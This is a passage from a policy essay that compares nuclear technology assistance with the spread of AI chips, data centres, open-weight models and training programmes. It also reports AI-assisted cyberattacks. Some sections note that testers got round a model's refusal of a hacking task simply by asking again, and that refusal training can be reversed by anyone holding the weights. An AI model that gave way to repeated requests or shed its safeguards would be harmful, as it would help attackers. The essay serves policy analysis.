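The paper lists several weaknesses in its analogy. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder for customs officers to detect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspections also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises. Anyone who can download a model's weights can skip the expensive training stage, and there is no close nuclear parallel to this shortcut.

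The case for controlling chips has weakened in one respect since 2024. In September of that year, Belfield wrote that most assessments found chip smuggling to be relatively small and insignificant. Since then, the head of the largest chip company has acknowledged smuggling in its supply chain, and the US government has had to extend its controls to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

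### Chips that the recipient owns

Owning chips gives a country the most independence. It can decide which models to train and run, keep the results secret and train its own staff on the machines.

Chips age much faster than reactors. The CIRUS reactor had been running for fourteen years when India exploded a device made with plutonium from it. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), assumes that data centres replace their chips every four years. Belfield argues that because chips age so fast, cutting off the supply is effective, since a country cannot stockpile them and must keep buying new ones to stay competitive.

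He is right about a country trying to keep up with the leaders, but old chips keep working. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability. A stockpile that nobody adds to can therefore become more dangerous even as it falls further behind each year. Cutting off new chips slows a recipient's efforts to keep up, but does little to stop it from using abilities that its existing chips can already support.

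Suppliers also have trouble seeing what happens to chips after a sale. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

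Nvidia's attempt to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, shows how hard checking can be. Huang said that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. It has found no proof that the company smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when a government restricts their access, but they are backed by a treaty, whereas Nvidia could only refuse further sales.

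Engineers may be able to make exported chips easier to control. Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to disposal. It could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced AI chips. Belfield also proposes later adding hardware that could confirm a chip's location or disable it remotely, but O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such hardware would withstand a well-funded government trying to defeat it. Until that is known, a supplier should assume that it can withhold future shipments but cannot recall chips it has already exported.

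### Data centres that the supplier's companies run abroad

A supplier keeps far more control when it runs a data centre abroad than when it sells chips outright. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya, an example from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, remains largely a foreign operation. The host does not automatically control the models, and the systems fall behind without regular updates from the provider. The operator knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, and it can close an account the same day.

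The host country also gains some control because the machines are on its territory. It can tax them, require the operator to keep data in the country or work with local partners, and press for the transfer of skills. It could also seize the site, and would then have working chips unless someone had found a reliable way to disable them from abroad. Iran similarly kept its American-supplied reactor after 1979.

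Even if the operator took its chips home, the host would keep the data centre's power supply, which takes the longest to arrange. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the economics of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than the price of electricity. A one-year delay costs an American project about $550 million. New data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. A host with a powered, cooled building and trained staff could install another supplier's chips much sooner than a country that had to build from scratch. This head start is the closest parallel in computing to Fuhrmann's mechanism.

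A cut-off would also hurt the supplier. In the same model, a 100-megawatt data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A company with that much invested in a country, and a government that counts the country as a partner, would have reasons to overlook a moderate amount of misuse. The United States could make exceptions, as it did when it waived nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan.

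### Remote access

With remote access, the supplier keeps the chips, the building and the power supply, and can end the service immediately. This seems to solve the problem O'Keefe describes, in which a recipient defects and keeps the assets.

What a customer keeps when remote access ends depends on what it rents the machines for. If it is running someone else's model, it receives answers, much as a country that imports electricity receives power without a reactor, and it loses nearly everything when the service ends. If it is training its own model, it can download the weights at the end and keep them. Similarly, a country without an enrichment plant can send its uranium abroad for enrichment and bring it home ready for use.

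A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer buys and can usually tell a large training run from ordinary use, but it may not know what the model is for. Sastry and colleagues think monitoring the content of the work with current methods is probably too intrusive for governments to accept, and they suggest techniques that would verify a few facts about a job while keeping the rest private. A customer can also conceal its identity by using a subsidiary or an intermediary in another country. Remote access is therefore the safest of the three arrangements for running models, but its main advantage for training is that the supplier has a chance to stop the job before it finishes.

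### American policy since 2025

The United States has changed its policy on how widely to share chips several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers according to their security ties with the United States. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and states under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

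Washington then began promoting exports. That same month it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with American companies running much of the computing. In July an executive order set up a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad. In November 2025 Washington approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, so under these two deals the recipients hold the chips themselves.

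Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States should work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily. They cite the Gulf governments' ties to China, their wish to use AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Fuhrmann found this combination of foreign technology and a threatened state the most dangerous.

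One proposal is for a loose coalition of democracies that would build AI infrastructure together, with export rules that favour its members. Nuclear suppliers also favoured allies and fellow democracies, which is probably safer than favouring countries because they share an enemy with the supplier. But the proposal is mainly meant to keep democracies ahead of China, and a government that helps with this can still misuse what it receives.

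In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau explained that companies could get around limits on physical shipments by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the main changes, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other states under a US arms embargo. They also need one to sell such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be diverted.

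Buyers with American headquarters are largely exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The rule treats chips operated by an American company as safer than chips owned by a foreign one, which fits the comparison above. Enforcement will depend on finding out who really controls a customer, and the Megaspeed inspections suggest that this will be slow. Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls.

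### What refusal costs

A country that cannot buy American chips may look elsewhere, as Miller warned about reactors. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to face competition from Chinese offers with fewer conditions. AI Frontiers adds that export controls give buyers a reason to develop substitutes, so the controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it permanently.

For now, China has few chips to offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its production of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025 and expect 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Advanced chips are also much harder to copy than the basic 1960s centrifuges that Kemp thinks developing countries can build, because chipmakers need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A country that Washington turns away today would therefore struggle to buy similar chips elsewhere or make its own.

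That could change. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. The main American controls, which began in October 2022, have probably given it a stronger reason to invest, though they cannot have been its original motive. Even a small share of a fast-growing market can be a large number of chips, and a buyer that only wants to run existing models may not need the best ones. If Chinese firms start exporting many chips, the United States will lose some of its ability to punish misuse by cutting off supplies. Countries that already have powered data centres and trained staff will find it easiest to switch suppliers.

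## Open models and training programmes: help that cannot be taken back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. By contrast, a company that rents out computing power can close an account, and a chip exporter can at least refuse the next order. Training programmes cannot take back the skills they teach either, but their organisers still choose whom to teach and what to teach them.

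### How a release differs from aid between states

When Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor, it dealt with one government, knew where the reactor was and could refuse to supply another. The developer of an open-weight model does not know who has it. The users may be hospitals, armies or criminals, and the developer cannot inspect what they do or switch off their copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

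Chips are the obvious constraint on who can use the largest models, which need a lot of them, but smaller models soon catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips were, as of August 2025, matching the leading models within a year or less. A government that is short of chips may therefore have to wait about a year for a given ability, but it will probably get it.

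Open release would also make Fuhrmann's comparison of heavily and lightly aided countries hard to repeat for AI. If every country can download the same model on the same day, there is no unaided group to compare, and researchers would struggle to detect even a large harmful effect. The nuclear studies cover only governments, so they are no guide to what criminals will do with a model.

### Why developers publish weights, and why others object

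Supporters of open models value ownership above all. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives three examples in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose cassava leaf disease on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released all of it, including the data. Krikorian argues that none of them could have rented what they needed, and that owning it is "the whole idea."

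In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed further benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can keep their data on their own machines, and the provider cannot change or withdraw a model they have come to rely on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. However, outside researchers can examine the finished model but often cannot find out how it came to be that way. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

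Governments also see open models as a way to compete. The Trump administration argued in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that open models could become global standards and therefore had geostrategic value. Chinese companies have since made many of the best ones. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (November 2026) that American officials were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen model.

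Miller's case for selling reactors was similar, except that reactor sales gave the United States something it could withhold. An American open model may win users from a Chinese one and get them used to American tools, but the United States can't threaten to take it away.

Critics of release mostly worry that it is permanent. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair its safeguards. AISI points out that a developer loses these options once the weights are public, so releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training.

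Recent open models had weak safeguards even before anyone removed them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete the test. AISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got round this by asking again.

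Few people on either side want to release everything or nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where society can manage the risks, combined with public investment in monitoring, evaluating and responding to misuse. This condition is sensible, but few countries could meet it today, and a released model becomes available in every country at once.

### How far open models trail

Open models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. Using an index that combines many tests of ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to match scores that the leading closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

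The lag may be longer on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and several closed models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks and a model from November 2025 on the networks. It stalled after step 11 of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten for most of 2025.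 In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

The simulated networks had no defenders, so success on them overstates what a model could do against a well-run company. The low cost is more worrying. A full attempt at a network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with a closed model.

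AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools without safeguards. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

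### Attacks with open models

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

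The NCSC's account supports only part of the case against open models. Attackers can also misuse closed models through resellers, so the release of open models cannot explain the whole rise. But a company can cut off a reseller once it finds one, while nobody can cut off a downloaded copy. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave them no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI had still made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and a fall in cost is enough for Fuhrmann's mechanism to apply.

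An experiment by Epoch AI shows how a lower cost can matter. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can respond by shipping updates sooner, but they have to do so for every program whose fixes are public.

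### What one more release adds

A developer can fairly argue that its model adds little if a comparable one is already available. For example, by Raschka's measure, the most capable open model available to download on 3 December was already 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. Ergo might still help an attacker if it were cheaper, ran on smaller machines or refused fewer requests, but its general ability would not be new.

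By contrast, a model released ahead of other open models can bring the danger forward. Suppose a closed model with a dangerous capability appears on 1 January, and open models would normally match it on 1 July. A developer that releases an equally capable open model on 1 March brings the danger forward by four months. A similar release by another developer in April would add almost no further danger. The harm from the March release depends on what defenders would have done in those four months.

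The argument that a rival will soon publish something similar is weaker when every developer uses it. Only a few companies release models near the frontier, so a decision by two or three of them to wait could lengthen the lag for everybody. A release also helps people build the next model. The NCSC judged in an earlier assessment that capable open models probably make it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, for defence as well as attack.

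### The IAEA's technical cooperation projects

International training programmes have a closer nuclear precedent than open models do. Through technical cooperation, the IAEA provides experts, equipment and training to member states that ask for them. Brown and Kaplow studied these projects in their 2014 article *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, which also found that bilateral aid was no longer statistically significant.

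Brown and Kaplow separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, from projects in medicine, farming and other fields. When they raised the number of fuel-cycle projects in their model from 0.7 to 4.1, the predicted probability of a weapons programme rose more than fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent. They found no such rise for other projects.

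Comparing the two kinds of project is useful because both went through the same agency. If governments that were keen on foreign technology in general also tended to want bombs, medical and farming projects should have predicted weapons programmes too. The comparison makes that explanation unlikely, but reverse causation remains a serious possibility, because a government that already wanted a bomb would ask for help with uranium rather than crops.

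Brown and Kaplow also tested the timing of projects and weapons programmes to address this problem. But researchers can date a weapons programme only from decisions that later became known, so a minister who already privately wanted a bomb may still have requested the projects. Few weapons programmes began between 1972 and 2000, which is also a weakness, as it was for Fuhrmann.

The IAEA's project reviews were too weak to catch such a minister. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that American officials checking proposed projects for proliferation risks often had little more information than a title. A title such as "uranium exploration" may be enough to raise a concern, but officials need more detail to resolve it.

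Diplomats have applied a similar distinction. In November 2006 the IAEA's board withheld help that Iran had requested for a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Iran had presented the project as a matter of reactor safety. The next month the UN Security Council limited the agency's technical cooperation with Iran largely to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The agency then suspended about 20 of its 55 projects there and continued the rest.

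### Which kinds of AI training carry the risk

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists ways a country might share the benefits of AI. The country could provide resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and information about training methods. It could also give access to finished systems, or transfer money from AI companies' profits or the taxes on them. The report describes basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals as promising and low-risk enough to begin at once.

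Their low-risk options correspond fairly well to the IAEA's work in medicine and farming. Learning to use a program that reads chest X-rays does not teach a nurse to build a weapon. The parallel weakens when a course teaches people to adapt models, which many local uses require. Breeding a hardier crop with radiation teaches nobody to enrich uranium, but an engineer who can retrain an open model to recognise cassava disease can use much the same methods to remove its safeguards.

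Training people to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, is the closest counterpart to a nuclear fuel-cycle project. The knowledge is scarce, much of it comes from practice, and trainees take it home with them. Fuhrmann had the same worry about teaching nuclear scientists. The knowledge is less useful without a large supply of chips, so a supplier that provides both training and chips is giving something closer to sensitive nuclear assistance.

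Safety testing is harder to classify. Governments need people who can check a model before a ministry or hospital relies on it, and a country without them has to trust the seller. But a tester looking for dangerous abilities has to learn how to draw them out. According to the NCSC, developers first designed the kind of software behind the autumn's attacks for "red teaming", in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Organisers could reduce the risk by teaching general methods widely and sharing the most dangerous test material only with a small group. However, the Arak request suggests that governments will disagree about what counts as safety.

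Most international programmes announced so far offer the safer kinds of help. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Divided equally among 100 countries, that would be $30 million each, which is enough for useful local services but far too little to train a leading model. Providing computing power would need more care than the other help if a few countries received most of it.

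China announced its own action plan in September 2024, with ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. These short courses are unlikely to teach a government much that is dangerous. The plan also covers infrastructure, which could give the host country more capability than the courses would. China probably transfers more through its open-weight models, which governments can download without joining a programme.

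More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration from the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. It includes a shared collection of successful AI applications and guidance on training workers, both of which are low-risk. A second collection, of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, concerns safety testing. A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI promotes access to basic resources, so its risk depends on which resources countries eventually share. All of these are voluntary, and none is intended to teach countries how to build frontier models.

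### The objection that restriction preserves dependence

Many recipients want more than the low-risk options. Dennis and colleagues describe the recipients' worry as technological dependency, in which a country runs its economy and public services on foreign AI but has little influence over how companies develop it. A programme that teaches people only to use other countries' models can improve a health service without ending this dependence. Governments that want self-determination ask for help mainly to get the skills and computing power that suppliers would rather withhold.

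Nuclear policy provoked the same complaint. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, attacked the non-proliferation system's unequal terms as "nuclear apartheid". The objection is stronger for AI, because a country would find it harder to do without AI than without reactors.

Dennis and colleagues list several motives for suppliers, including economic development, self-determination, and geopolitical aims such as winning partners, opening markets and persuading states to accept common safety rules. They warn that sharing could increase risks by spreading dangerous abilities or intensifying competition, and that powerful states could use it to coerce weaker ones. Sharing could also be politically unworkable, conflict with the suppliers' other aims, or be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway.

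The threat of cutting off supply can both restrain a country's weapons programme and coerce that country. Miller credits the threat of a fuel cut-off with helping to stop Taiwan's weapons programme, and Chips for Peace would use access to chips in a similar way. Dennis and colleagues observe that a supplier with geopolitical aims may see an advantage in leverage that a country seeking self-determination sees as a danger. A promise to cut off access only for specified misuse, with an outside body to judge disputes, would address part of that country's objection, but not if it doubts the supplier will keep the promise.

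Such a country has good reason to prefer an open model, even one a few months behind, because no foreign government can switch it off. Tighter conditions on rented services and chips may therefore move some users to the models that suppliers control least.
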